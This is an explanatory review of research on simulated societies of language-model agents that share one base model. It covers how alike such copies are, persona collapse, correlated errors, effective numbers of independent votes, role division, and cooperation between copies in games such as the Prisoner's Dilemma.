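# Simulated AI societies built on one base model: effects on coalitions, collusion and dominance

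## What is a one-model population, and what counts as power in a simulation?

A simulated AI society is a computer program in which many agents, each running on a large language model, share an environment for hours or weeks. The agents talk, trade, vote, set prices or post messages, and researchers record what the group does. Some researchers use these societies as cheap substitutes for human groups. Others study the agents themselves, because companies have begun to deploy many language-model agents that have to deal with one another.

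In most of these studies every agent runs on the same model, as Roytburg and Ippolito note in *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026). Twenty-five such agents have different names and biographies but may share one temperament, whereas the people in a human town vary in how generous, brave or agreeable they are. If the agents do share a temperament, some of what researchers report about alliances, price-fixing and hierarchy among them reflects that temperament.

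A one-model population, or monoculture, is a group of agents that all run on the same model. The word "monoculture" comes from farming, where one pathogen can destroy a whole crop of identical plants. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) use it for many decision-makers who rely on the same algorithm. They proved that two firms sharing one ranking of job candidates can make worse hires on average than if each had used its own judgement, even when the shared ranking is more accurate.

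### The parts of an agent

An agent is built around a base model, a neural network that takes in text and produces a continuation. On its own, the model retains nothing between calls and can only produce text. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes the rest of the agent as scaffolding, meaning ordinary software that feeds observations to the model and turns its output into actions. The prompt is the text the software gives the model at each call, containing a name, a job, a personality, the rules and the present situation. Memory is text stored outside the model, and the software copies selected items from it into the prompt. Tools are functions the agent can call, such as casting a vote or sending money. A typical agent runs in a loop of planning, acting and observing the result.

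Separate memories make copies of a model diverge to some extent, but the base model also shapes those memories. *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) introduced the standard design in Smallville, a small video-game town with 25 inhabitants. Everything an inhabitant perceives goes into a time-stamped list. When the inhabitant has to act, the software scores each entry for recency, relevance to the situation and importance, and puts the entries with the highest totals into the prompt. The model itself rates importance from 1 to 10 (tidying a room got a 2, asking someone out on a date an 8). Once the importance scores of recent events add up to 150, the model also writes "reflections", general conclusions that go back into the list and shape later plans. So even when two inhabitants have quite different lives, the same model rates the importance of their experiences and draws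 general conclusions from them.

To make a society, researchers put such agents into an environment with a shared state, a turn order and some rules. In Roytburg and Ippolito's social network, a simple case, each agent gets a persona taken from the profile and past posts of a real agent on Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents. At every step, a random 30% of the agents read a feed weighted towards recent and much-discussed posts, then write a post or comment that the others can see from the next step on. The prompt never includes the name of the model behind any agent.

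A population's composition is the number of agents running on each model. Four agents on one model make a 4:0 population, two on each of two models make 2:2, and four agents on four models make 1:1:1:1. A population with more than one model is mixed. The notation doesn't show which models are used, which can matter as much as the number of agents on each. The experimenter also has to decide which model runs which persona. Roytburg and Ippolito, who ran 10:10, 10:10:10 and 10:10:10:10 populations, rotated the models among the personas because a model that happened to get the more interesting characters would otherwise look more popular than it is.

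### How much do the agents share?

"The same model" covers several situations, and it helps to keep them apart.

The most extreme case is a population of copies with the same weights (the numbers that training sets inside the network) and the same prompt. Altera's *Project Sid* (2024), a set of simulations in the video game Minecraft, is evidence that such copies can still behave differently. Altera gave 30 agents in a village the same personality traits, the same memories of the place and the same goal of building an efficient village. Within twenty minutes they had settled into different jobs, including farmer, miner, guard and blacksmith. When Altera removed the software modules that agents use to form a picture of one another, the jobs became alike and did not last. The division of labour therefore seems to come from interaction. However, Altera used a language model, GPT-4o, to infer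 the job titles from the agents' stated goals, so the variety partly depends on how the model labelled them.

Far more often, researchers keep one set of weights and vary the prompt. Smallville's inhabitants each had a one-paragraph biography. Altera's largest analysed run had 500 agents, nearly all with randomly generated personalities. In *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*, Wu, Peng and colleagues (2025) warn that the variety researchers put into a simulation does not guarantee variety in the agents' behaviour. They say language models drift towards an "average persona", which is typical of the population but underrepresents its extremes.

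Prompts also have unintended effects. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, using a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does. They gave agents the same strategic persona in different layouts, such as plain prose and a table. Changing the layout alone moved the cooperation rate by 76 percentage points on one model and by one point on another. In a one-model population, a formatting choice like this can push every agent in the same direction.

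A population can also be drawn from one developer's family of models, such as a large and a small version, two generations, or several fine-tuned variants (trained further on narrower material). By the definition above, a large and a small version together count as a mixed population, though probably a narrow one. Reid and colleagues give an invented example of how little such variation may help. Five fraud-detection agents, all fine-tuned from one base model, miss the same new scheme because it exploits a phrase that the base model misreads, and the system reports high confidence because all five agree.

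Even models from different developers have much in common. Reid and colleagues list overlapping training data (much of it from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages), similar network designs, and similar methods of tuning models on human ratings. A 1:1:1:1 population, an equal mix of models from four companies, is therefore less varied than it seems, and a result that holds in it might still reflect something that all current models share.

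Surveys of the field tend to blur these distinctions. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), an audit of 576 simulation studies, found that 85.4% passed its test for diversity among agents. But a study can pass with well-grounded personas alone, so we cannot tell from this figure how many used more than one model.

### Why one model became the default

Cost, convenience and experimental control are the obvious candidates, and the two best-known early projects give surprisingly little support to any of them.

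Smallville ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, the model then behind ChatGPT. Park and colleagues explain that access to the stronger GPT-4 was by invitation only. They report that two simulated days took several real days and cost thousands of dollars, but they don't give cost as a reason for using a single model. It would be an odd reason, since 25 agents cost about the same on two equally priced models as on one. In Altera's tests of individual agents, only GPT-4o, then its newest model, could make the progress in Minecraft that the project needed. In both cases the builders seem to have taken the best model they could get and given it to every agent. This is an inference, but it fits what they wrote better than an explanation based on cost. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) also suggests that a limited budget doesn't require a single model, because it used cheaper models to keep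 a long simulation affordable and still put four developers' models into one world.

Convenience is the better supported explanation, at least outside research. Reid and colleagues call a single shared base model the status quo in organisations, because making agents different takes resources and a standardised system is easier to maintain and predict. Control is a plausible explanation for experiments, since a researcher testing the effect of network shape or personality will want to hold the model fixed. This is sound practice, but it shows the effect only for that model, and problems arise when the conclusion omits that limit.

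### Coalition, collusion and dominance

Power in a simulated society can mean several things, and researchers measure them differently.

A coalition is a set of agents that vote together or ally with one another. One can simply count declared ties: agents in Akkil and colleagues' world can label each other collaborator, rival or best friend, and ten agents allow 90 such one-way labels. Votes and messages need more care, because some agreement happens by chance. Roytburg and Ippolito's measure for comments deals with this by comparing what happened with what random mixing would produce:

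H = (observed share ÷ expected share) − 1

In a 10:10 population, the chance that a random comment is between two agents on model A is 10/20 × 9/19, or about 24%. If such comments make up 33% of the total, H is about +0.4, meaning that agents on model A comment on each other about 40% more often than chance would predict. H can be calculated the same way for alliances.

Collusion is behaviour that keeps profits above the competitive level. Economists take as the competitive level the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no seller can gain by changing its own price alone. The collusion index places average profit on a scale where that level is 0 and the profit of a joint monopoly is 1:

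collusion index = (average profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

If sellers would earn 10 each under competition and 20 each as a joint monopoly, and they actually earn 16, the index is 0.6. The index doesn't measure how the sellers reached that outcome. Two copies of a model with a stable tendency to open at a high price can score well above zero without exchanging any messages.

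Dominance is lasting control, by some agents or by one norm, over resources, decisions or the behaviour of others. For resources, the usual measure is the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone holds the same amount and approaches 1 when one agent holds nearly everything. It can mislead in small societies. Akkil and colleagues compute it over surviving agents only, so the death of the poorest agents can make a world look more equal, and survival is worth counting separately. For attention, one measure is a group's share of all comments divided by its share of the population, where 1 is a fair share.

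Influence over norms is harder to measure, but Altera did so through tax payments in a Minecraft society. Under a 20% tax, 25 ordinary agents lived alongside three who campaigned against taxation. The society amended its constitution halfway through, and in one such run average payments fell from 20% to 9% of an agent's goods. Payments stayed level in a control condition with a frozen constitution, so the three campaigners influenced the 25 voters through the change in law. The result might not hold if the voters ran on several different models, since an argument that works on one copy of a model has a fair chance of working on the rest.

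In a one-model population, an agent or a norm can come to dominate, but one model cannot dominate another because all the agents run on the same model.

### Agreement, or a habit of saying yes

In one of Akkil and colleagues' worlds, ten agents on a single Claude model cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, and 98% of the votes were in favour. The institutions may have worked, with the agents discussing ideas, dropping the unpopular ones and voting only on what most of them already wanted. Or this model may tend to say yes to reasonable-sounding proposals.

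Some arithmetic shows how hard the two are to tell apart. Suppose ten agents never discuss anything, and each votes yes 98% of the time regardless of the proposal. They will be unanimous in about 82% of votes. If proposals need seven yes votes to pass, about three in 100,000 will fail. Any two agents will agree about 96% of the time, so a naive count of who votes with whom would make the whole society look like one coalition, even though no agent has persuaded or bargained with another.

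There were signs of this in Smallville. Other agents suggested that Isabella, who was planning a Valentine's Day party, include a Shakespeare reading and a professional networking event. Neither suited her character, but she rarely refused a suggestion, and she eventually began to say she was interested in literature. Park and colleagues suspected that instruction tuning, the stage of training that makes a model follow requests, had made the agents too cooperative. An observer who saw only the town's records might have attributed Isabella's new interest to social influence.

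Identical agents can still teach us something about societies. Wu and colleagues point to the economist Thomas Schelling's 1971 model, in which households that all follow the same mild preference about their neighbours end up in sharply segregated districts. That pattern does come from interaction, even though every household follows the same rule. But Schelling wrote the rule down, so anyone can check what follows from it and what happens under a different one, whereas nobody wrote down the rule by which a language model votes. Repeating the simulation a hundred times with the same model would give a more precise figure than 98%, but it wouldn't show which of the two readings is correct.

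## How alike are agents that share a base model?

If ten copies of a model all vote yes, it helps to know how often they would have given the same answer without interacting. The agreement rate is how often two independent agents give the same answer to the same question. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, measured it for 16 language models and 301 people, using twelve open-ended requests such as naming any city, colour or car manufacturer.

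The questions came in three versions. In the picking version, any valid answer would do. In the coordination version, a subject earned a reward only by giving the same answer as another subject, with no chance to communicate. In the divergence version, a subject earned the reward only by giving a different answer from the other subject. The human subjects, all in the United States, each saw one version and could win a dollar. The models got a prompt describing the reward. Each model answered each question 50 times per version, in separate calls with no shared memory, for a total of 28,800 answers.

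To get the agreement rate, one takes every pair of answers and counts the share that match. If a model says Toyota 40 times and Ford 10 times, the rate is (40 × 39 + 10 × 9) ÷ (50 × 49), or about 67%. The averages over all twelve questions were:

| Pair | Picking | Coordination | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 36% | 52% | 8% |

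When nothing was at stake, copies of a model matched each other about four times as often as people did. When asked to name a car manufacturer, the models answered Toyota 92% of the time, while people's most common answer, Ford, made up 29% of their answers. In samples of 50 answers, people gave about 19 different answers per question and Claude 4 Sonnet gave fewer than two. The match rate ranged from 28% for a small DeepSeek model to 92% for Google's Gemma 3 27B, and all 16 models were above the human rate.

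The divergence result is more surprising because differing should be easy. A player who chooses at random from n possible answers will match the other player 1/n of the time, so with months of the year, random choice fails at coordination but succeeds at divergence eleven times in twelve. People almost always managed to differ. Copies of a model gave the same answer in more than a quarter of pairs, and Gemma's copies did so in 93%.

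Clashes like these can lead to worse results. Ballestero and colleagues give the example of two firms whose AI agents screen the same applicants, half of them highly productive. Each agent can study either CVs or cover letters, which are equally informative. If the two agents study different documents, 73% of the people each firm hires are highly productive. If both study the same one, only 69% are, because the agents make the same mistakes.

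### Habit and strategy

Ballestero and colleagues distinguish two sources of similarity. Primary monoculture is the similarity that exists without any incentive, as measured in the picking version. Strategic monoculture is the adjustment agents make when matching or differing is rewarded. On average, the models' similarity rose by 14 percentage points when they were rewarded for matching and fell by 31 when they were rewarded for differing.

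The answers show that the models did more than repeat their habitual choices when coordinating. When they only had to name a positive number, 7 and 42 were the favourites and about 6% of answers were 1. When they were rewarded for matching, 79% were 1. The models had moved to what Schelling called a focal point, an option that stands out to everyone, like the Eiffel Tower as a meeting place in Paris. This fits their written reasoning, which was mostly about what the other player would probably choose or which option was obvious in the coordination version, and mostly about finding something obscure in the divergence version. But copies tend to find the same obscure thing. The pentagon was not among the five most common shapes in the picking version, but it made up 20% of the shapes in the divergence version.

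Some of the 58% reflects models answering without much thought. The coordination and divergence prompts told the models to think thoroughly, but the picking prompt did not. When the researchers added that instruction to the picking prompt, self-agreement fell from 57% to 45% among the 14 models still available. The models' response to coordination incentives therefore looks stronger than the original 14 points. A few models responded poorly, though. For example, copies of Claude 4 Sonnet matched less often when matching was rewarded (79%) than when it wasn't (89%).

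The copies reached 72% without communicating, so when agents that share a model all settle on one leader or price, they may not have negotiated.

### Randomness and knowing the other player

Raising the temperature, the setting that controls how much chance enters into a model's choice of words, can make copies less alike. Ballestero and colleagues reran the experiment with ten models at the highest and lowest temperatures each one allowed. High temperature reduced agreement in all three versions, and low temperature increased it. But even at the highest setting, copies gave the same answer more often than people did, both when matching was rewarded and when differing was. A higher temperature makes each copy give its most likely answers less often, but those answers are still the same for every copy.

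Telling models explicitly to randomise reduced agreement more than rewarding them for differing. The researchers told each model to list 100 valid answers, or as many as exist, and then choose one at random. Self-agreement fell to 12%, against 26% for the same models in the divergence version. So the models can produce plenty of answers and vary them more than they did when rewarded for differing. They still don't randomise well, since choosing evenly from such lists would give a rate of roughly 2%. Copies agreed least when one chose from a list and the other simply tried to be different. Their agreement fell to 4%, which is the human level and lower than when both randomised.

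Telling a model about the other player had little effect on how often the two agreed. When the prompt described the other player as an identical copy, agreement rose by 1.7 points in coordination and fell by 2.0 in divergence. Describing it as another person changed the rates by about a point. The models' written reasoning mentioned randomising more often when the other player was described as a copy, so they registered the information but made little use of it. Both players in these games have the same goal, and information about similarity could matter more where their interests conflict.

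### Do personas help?

Most builders of simulated societies rely on personas for variety. Ballestero and colleagues wrote 50 personas based on the age, gender, occupation, ethnicity and education of their human subjects. The personas brought the copies closer to human behaviour in all three versions, but the copies still made the same choice significantly more often than people did when they were rewarded for differing. Across all pairs of models, the personas worsened coordination and did not improve divergence.

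Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Chameleon's Limit*, studied whole populations and found what they call persona collapse, in which personas that should behave differently give similar answers. They gave eight models 1,144 personas, each with 26 attributes such as country, politics and hobbies, and had each persona complete a 44-item personality questionnaire. They then drew a neighbourhood around each of 2,058 American respondents and counted how many contained at least one simulated person. The share ranged from 6% to 80% across models. Even in the model that reached 80%, the personas' answers varied in only about half as many independent ways as the humans' did. Increasing the population from 50 personas to 1,100 barely helped.

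Making agents stick more closely to their personas has its own drawbacks. In the models that followed assigned traits best, personas described as high and low on a trait differed by more than six standard deviations, while psychologists call a gap of two "huge". The comparison with ordinary human groups is somewhat unfair because a prompt that assigns "high" or "low" invites exaggeration, but a population sorted into extremes still represents a town poorly. Further training for role-play narrowed the range of answers from two different base models.

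Collapse also depends on the task. One role-play model answered 84% of the personality items with the neutral "3" but used the widest range of answers of any model on moral dilemmas. Diversity on one questionnaire therefore may not carry over to voting or trade. Xiao and colleagues tested mostly open models of modest size, and no general-purpose model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so the largest systems may do better.

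Longer biographies do not reliably make agents more distinct. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) reports that adding attributes moved personas closer together in the models' internal representations. Simple personas also predicted people's responses to advertisements, emails and social media posts better than elaborate ones did. One likely reason is that models use only some of what a biography contains. When Xiao and colleagues' personas introduced themselves in free text, 89% mentioned their gender and 86% their country, but only 23% mentioned their social class.

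The most relevant finding for simulated votes may come from *Distribution-First Population Simulation* (2026), in which separately sampled characters each chose among a few options. In 85% of cases, the choices collapsed onto one option, usually the one that seemed rationally correct. Choices clustered most in scenarios with a single sensible answer and least where the characters faced a real trade-off, so a simulated town voting on reasonable-sounding proposals is close to the worst case.

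### Values in a population built on one model

In *Beyond Alignment*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents with different nationalities keep different values. In their main experiment, five agents with Brazilian, Chinese, Mexican, Nigerian and New Zealand identities answered 223 questions from the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll. The diversity score is the average distance between two agents' answers, on a scale where 100 is the greatest disagreement possible. The five real countries score 44.1. When all five agents ran on the same model, none of the 18 models reached that score. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 36.1, GPT-5.4 scored 25.1 and the lowest scored 20.4.

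Even these scores overstate how varied the models' answers are, because random variation in sampling alone produced scores of 7 to 15. The human score uses only the most common answer in each country, so it leaves out all the disagreement among, say, Nigerians. The difference in diversity between a simulated town and a real one is therefore probably wider than the gap in scores.

Across the 18 models, a system's diversity had almost no correlation (−0.12) with how closely each agent matched its own country. An agent representing Brazil can match that country reasonably well even when the group as a whole is too uniform, so testing agents one at a time doesn't reveal the uniformity.

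Choosing different cultures for the agents didn't close the diversity gap with real countries. For three recent models, Xu and colleagues tried every possible group of five from 19 cultures, and the most diverse group scored 35.5. The gap grew as they added agents. Letting the agents see one another's answers before responding lowered diversity by another 1.3 points on average. Mixing models helped a little. Of all 1.89 million ways to assign 18 models to the five cultures, the most diverse scored only 1.65 points above the best single model.

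### Different brands are not independent minds

Mixing models from six families probably adds so little because even different models often agree. With nothing at stake, two different models give the same answer in 36% of pairs, more than twice the human rate (see the table above).

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on questions both got wrong. They excluded questions that either model got right because two good models will agree on most exam questions simply by both being right. On one set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options, random choice among the wrong options would produce a match a third of the time, but pairs drawn from 71 models matched 60% of the time. On another leaderboard, with 349 mostly open models and up to ten options per question, pairs matched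 42% of the time, against 13% by chance.

On the larger leaderboard, having the same developer was associated with a match rate about 7 points higher, and having the same base architecture with one about 8 points higher, with other characteristics held fixed. Models of similar size also made more similar mistakes. Kim and colleagues did not trace the cause, but developers tend to reuse training data and tuning methods, so their models can inherit the same gaps and errors.

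Larger and more accurate models make more similar mistakes, even when they come from different developers and have different architectures. This may be because weak models make many kinds of mistakes, while strong models fail mainly on questions that are misleadingly worded or involve a widely repeated falsehood. Errors in the answer key would have a similar effect, because two strong models would both give the right answer and the test would record a shared mistake. Either way, a researcher who fills a simulation with the best model from each company may get less variety than the company names suggest. Those names can be misleading in other ways too. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

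### How many independent votes?

A standard formula from survey statistics turns correlation into a count of independent opinions. Suppose N agents vote, and any two votes have correlation r. The average of N independent votes has a variance of v/N, where v is the variance of one vote. Correlation multiplies that variance by 1 + (N − 1)r, because errors that agents share don't cancel out. The group is therefore as informative as this many independent voters:

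effective number = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1)r)

In a group of ten agents with r = 0.5, any two agree 75% of the time if yes and no are equally common overall, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The group's effective number is 10 ÷ 5.5, or about 1.8. Adding agents hardly helps, since the effective number is only 1.98 for a hundred agents and can never exceed 1/r, which is 2 here.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven families that had to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, so the nine models counted as about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong together on 51 of 1,000 questions, whereas nine independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. Rewording the prompt or raising the temperature made almost no difference, and asking the models to reason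 step by step made their errors more alike. People aren't fully independent either. Kohli estimates that ten human judgements on the same questions count as about 5.8 independent ones.

How much model family matters seems to depend on the task. Kohli found a correlation of about 0.44 between models from the same family and 0.39 between models from different families, a very small difference. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check product labels, found a wider gap, with correlations of 0.53 within families and 0.34 between them. Its 21 judges were still equivalent to only 2.6 independent ones.

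The formula assumes that all pairs of agents are about equally correlated, and it applies to averages and majority votes. It would be a poor guide to a simulation where one unusual agent can found a rival party.

### Correlated relative to what?

Copies' answers can correctly be treated as either independent or highly correlated, because correlation depends on what one already knows. Ballestero and colleagues sampled their copies separately, with no shared memory, so the answers were independent, while the effective-number formula treats copies as highly correlated.

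Imagine a proposal on which half of all models vote yes with probability 85% and the other half with probability 15%. Someone picks a model at random and runs ten copies of it. Once we know that the model is an 85% model, one copy's vote tells us nothing about the next copy's, so the ten votes are independent draws from one distribution. If we don't know which kind of model it is, the first yes makes a second yes much more likely. The correlation is the variance of the yes-probabilities across models divided by the total variance of a vote, or 0.35² ÷ 0.25 = 0.49. So the ten copies count as ten votes on the question of what this model does, and as about 1.8 votes on the question of what language models in general do. (All this holds only while the copies are apart. Once they read each other's messages, their answers depend on each other in the ordinary way as well.)

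A single model's answers are also correlated across questions. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning*, had single models answer each maths problem 32 times. The 32 attempts at any given problem were independent, but some problems are easy for a model and others hopeless, so across the whole set its attempts succeed and fail together. The 32 attempts were equivalent to only 1.7 to 2.1 independent ones. One model was right 79% of the time. If its attempts had been fully independent, the majority answer would have been right virtually always, but it was right 82% of the time. Giving the attempts differently structured prompts cut the correlation by 16% on average across twelve benchmarks. A cut of that size would raise the number of effective votes among our ten agents from about 1.8 to about 2.1.

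Pooling correct and incorrect responses can also make a model's judgments look more correlated than they are. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) looked at models that repeatedly judge whether a response is correct. An accurate judge accepts correct responses and rejects incorrect ones, so its repeated judgments look highly correlated when the two groups are pooled. Two reasoning models seemed much more correlated than the rest, but the difference disappeared when the analysis separated the groups.

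### The choice of baseline

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) argue in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that there is no neutral measure of how much agreement is too much. A common baseline predicts agreement from accuracy alone, so two independent models that are each right half the time should agree on half the questions. But if half the questions are easy enough for any model and half are too hard for any, the two will succeed and fail on the same questions, and this would not show that they think alike.

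So they reanalysed the two leaderboards that Kim and colleagues had used, with a baseline from educational testing in which the chance of a right answer depends on the test-taker's ability and the question's difficulty. (Nikhil Garg is an author of both papers.) Much of the excess agreement disappeared. On the leaderboard of 14,042 questions, some correlations went from strongly positive to slightly negative.

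That doesn't show that the models are independent, because the analysis has to infer each question's difficulty from the models' own answers. When Jo and colleagues included only OpenAI's models, these seemed uncorrelated, because any question they all failed looked hard. Adding other companies' models showed that some of those questions were hard only for OpenAI's models, and the correlation reappeared. Monoculture is therefore hardest to detect when all the models share it. Jo and colleagues also prove that a baseline with enough hidden factors can explain away any pattern of agreement. They recommend choosing the baseline on theoretical grounds, comparing several reasonable ones and investigating where the results differ. When they did this for the leaderboard of mostly open models, the models fell into two clusters that matched their origins better than their accuracy or subject strengths.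 Jo and colleagues concluded that some monoculture there is real.

Gorecki and Hardt (2025) reached a similarly moderate view in *Monoculture or Multiplicity*, which tested 50 models on six prediction tasks. The models were similar, but they rarely all rejected the same person, and changing the prompt produced some variety even within one model.

The human baseline also depends on which people are sampled. Ballestero and colleagues compared the models with Americans, who have favourite cities and athletes in common because they share a culture. People from twenty countries would presumably match less than 14% of the time, which would make the models look even more uniform by comparison.

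Researchers cannot resolve this problem by studying a one-model population alone. The near-unanimous votes of the ten Claude agents could mean that the agents are alike or that the proposals were not open to dispute. The questions that all of OpenAI's models failed are ambiguous in the same way. To learn whether the proposals were open to dispute, researchers would have to add people or other models as voters, and the answer would depend partly on which voters they added.

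## Why would sharing a model change how agents cooperate and compete?

Copies of a model tend to give the same answer, and whether that helps them depends on the task. Two agents that have to meet do well if both name the same place, but if one has to lead and the other follow, they fail when both choose the same role. This holds whether or not they know that they share a model. If they know or can guess this, they may also reason that a copy will probably decide as they do, and cooperate where strangers would not.

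### When one agent must lead and the other yield

Suppose two agents have to fill two roles, leader and follower, and must choose at the same moment without talking. They run on the same model with the same prompt, so each chooses to lead with the same probability p. They succeed if one leads and the other yields, which can happen in two ways, so their chance of success is

2p(1 − p)

Suppose two agents succeed at a task only if one leads and the other yields, and each chooses its role independently. If both are copies of a model that chooses to lead with probability p, they succeed with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most one half, when p is one half. A strong disposition lowers the success rate, so copies that choose to lead 90% of the time split the roles in only 18% of attempts. Two agents with different probabilities p and q succeed with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p), which reaches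 100% if one always leads and the other always yields. Using two different models doesn't guarantee a higher success rate, because if both choose to lead 90% of the time, they also succeed in 18% of attempts.

Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, prove that when N identical agents each pick one of K options, the chance that they all pick different ones is at most (1 − 1/K)(1 − 2/K)…(1 − (N − 1)/K). With as many options as agents, that is 22% for three agents and under 4% for five. The limit depends only on N and K, so changing the model, shared prompt or temperature can't raise it. There is no such limit on picking the same option, because the agents can all assign it a probability of 1.

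Some shared resources need this kind of division. In one of Yuan and colleagues' tests, up to 100 agents harvest from a common pool. With 100 agents, the sustainable harvest is half a unit each, but agents can take only whole units, so the pool lasts only if half of them take one unit and the other half take nothing.

If one copy in a simulated society ends up leading and another following, the difference must come from their roles, position, history or chance, because both run on the same base model.

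### What breaks the symmetry

Yuan and colleagues tested most of these with pairs of agents running on one model, Qwen3.5-35B. Each pair had ten steps to collect eight targets, and the two agents acted simultaneously without exchanging messages. In the dividing version, an agent collected a target only if the other agent had not picked it in the same step. In the matching version, both agents had to pick the same target to collect it.

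The agents needed both distinct labels and a way to turn those labels into a division of work. With an ordinary prompt and no randomness, pairs labelled Leader and Follower never finished the dividing version, because the labels don't specify which agent should take which targets. The researchers then used a prompt that made each agent work out a division of labour for the whole team and take the part its role implied. With this prompt, pairs succeeded 0.7% of the time when both agents had the same description, 92.7% when they were called A0 and A1, and 100% when they were called Leader and Follower.

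Differences in position can greatly help agents divide targets between them, but can also prevent them from choosing the same one. When one agent saw the list of targets in reverse order, success in the dividing version rose from 41% to 95% with a standard prompt (reason first, then act). In the matching version, it fell from 97% to zero because each agent went for the most prominent item on its own list. In many simulated societies, the agents act in turn, which is also a difference in position because whoever speaks first can claim the job. A researcher who always uses the same order may mistake its effect for the rise of a leader.

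History helps only if the agents' histories differ. After two copies collide, they have both seen the same thing, so they tend to revise their choices in the same way and collide again. Asking each agent to predict its partner's move raised success in the dividing version to 73%, even though the predictions were right only about 30% of the time and did not improve as the agents saw more of each other's moves. Even a wrong prediction can lead two agents to choose differently. In the matching version, where the agents hardly needed to predict anything, their predictions were right more than 90% of the time. Over a longer run, agents accumulate private experiences, which may be how Altera's 30 villagers with identical traits settled into different jobs.

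Randomness helps agents coordinate much less when they draw separately than when they can see each other's draws. When pairs with identical descriptions drew separately, they divided the targets successfully in only 11% of attempts, even at the highest temperature tested. *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen, 2026) describes a known solution in which each agent announces a string of random bits, and the agents take roles in the order of their strings. With ten bits, two agents tie once in 1,024 attempts on average. Letting ordinary software generate the bits would be safer, since copies of a model asked to choose at random still pick the same things too often.

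Yuan and colleagues also gave one of the two agents a different model, Gemma-4-26B. Under five of the six existing prompting methods, the mixed pair divided the targets more successfully than two Qwen agents or two Gemma agents, though some of the differences were small. In the matching version, the mixed pair always scored between the two same-model pairs. That is roughly what the arithmetic predicts, but mixing models helped much less than giving the agents a clear rule for dividing the work.

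### Copies that learn

Karuturi, Bukkapatnam and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Symmetry Trap* that, under certain conditions, identical agents never learn to split roles. They study anti-coordination games, in which the players do best by choosing differently. The agents learn by gradient, meaning that each repeatedly adjusts its internal parameters in the direction that would raise its own payoff.

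In the leader-and-follower task, suppose two agents each earn 1 if one leads and the other yields, and 0 otherwise. If one agent leads with probability q, the other earns 1 − q on average by leading and q by yielding, so it should lead more often when q is below one half and less often when q is above. Two agents that start out identical always make the same adjustment, so they stay identical. Both end up leading half the time, and they split the roles successfully half the time.

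That resting point is unstable. If one agent starts out leading 51% of the time and the other 49%, the first learns to lead more and the second to lead less, until they split the roles every time. Identical agents miss this better outcome only because nothing makes their behavior diverge. Karuturi and colleagues call the resulting loss the Price of Monoculture. They also derive a threshold for how different the agents' architectures must be, below which the agents stay at the resting point.

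The proof requires a symmetric game and agents that start with the same parameters, learn by gradient, and receive the same adjustments. If each agent learned separately from its own noisy experience, small differences would arise and could grow.

A typical simulated society doesn't meet these conditions. The model's weights stay fixed during the run, and an agent changes only when the text in its prompt and memory changes. One copy may happen to write "I'll take charge" and the other "after you", and once those words are in both memories, the two agents face different situations. The proof is more relevant to training several agents with one shared set of weights, where every update applies to all of them.

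Karuturi and colleagues report large losses among language models playing repeated Hawk-Dove, a game in which two aggressive players hurt each other and an aggressive player exploits a timid one. The theorem can't explain these losses in models that don't learn by gradient while they play. A shared disposition would be enough to cause them, since two copies that both tend to be aggressive will keep clashing even without learning.

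### Should you cooperate with your copy?

Cooperation between copies raises a different problem, because here the best outcome for the pair is for both to do the same thing. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player's own payoffs might be:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| You defect | 5 | 1 |

You earn more by defecting whatever the other player does (5 rather than 3 if they cooperate, 1 rather than 0 if they defect). If both players reason this way, they get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that recent language models consistently defect when they play such a game once.

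Suppose the other player is an exact copy of you, facing the same prompt. Causal decision theory recommends the act that has the best effects. Your choice has no effect on your copy's choice, so the theory still recommends defecting. Evidential decision theory recommends the act that would be the best news to learn you had chosen. Your cooperating is strong evidence that your copy is cooperating too, so you should expect a payoff of 3 if you cooperate and 1 if you defect, and the theory recommends cooperating.

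Philosophers disagree about which is right, and for humans the question has been mostly academic, since nobody has an exact copy. Agents on one model come much closer to being exact copies, but they may still choose differently if their prompts or memories differ. A theory of partial similarity would therefore be useful.

### The similarity equilibrium

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) offers one explanation. Its theory covers symmetric games, in which all players have the same options and payoffs. Everyone starts with the same strategy s, and one player considers switching to another strategy s′. That player assumes that each of the others will make the same switch with probability b, the similarity, whereas standard game theory assumes that the others will stick with s. If no switch looks profitable given b, s is a similarity equilibrium.

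When b is 0, nobody follows the switch and the definition reduces to the ordinary Nash equilibrium. When b is 1, everybody follows, so the players can settle only on the strategy that is best for everyone when everyone uses it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, that strategy is to cooperate.

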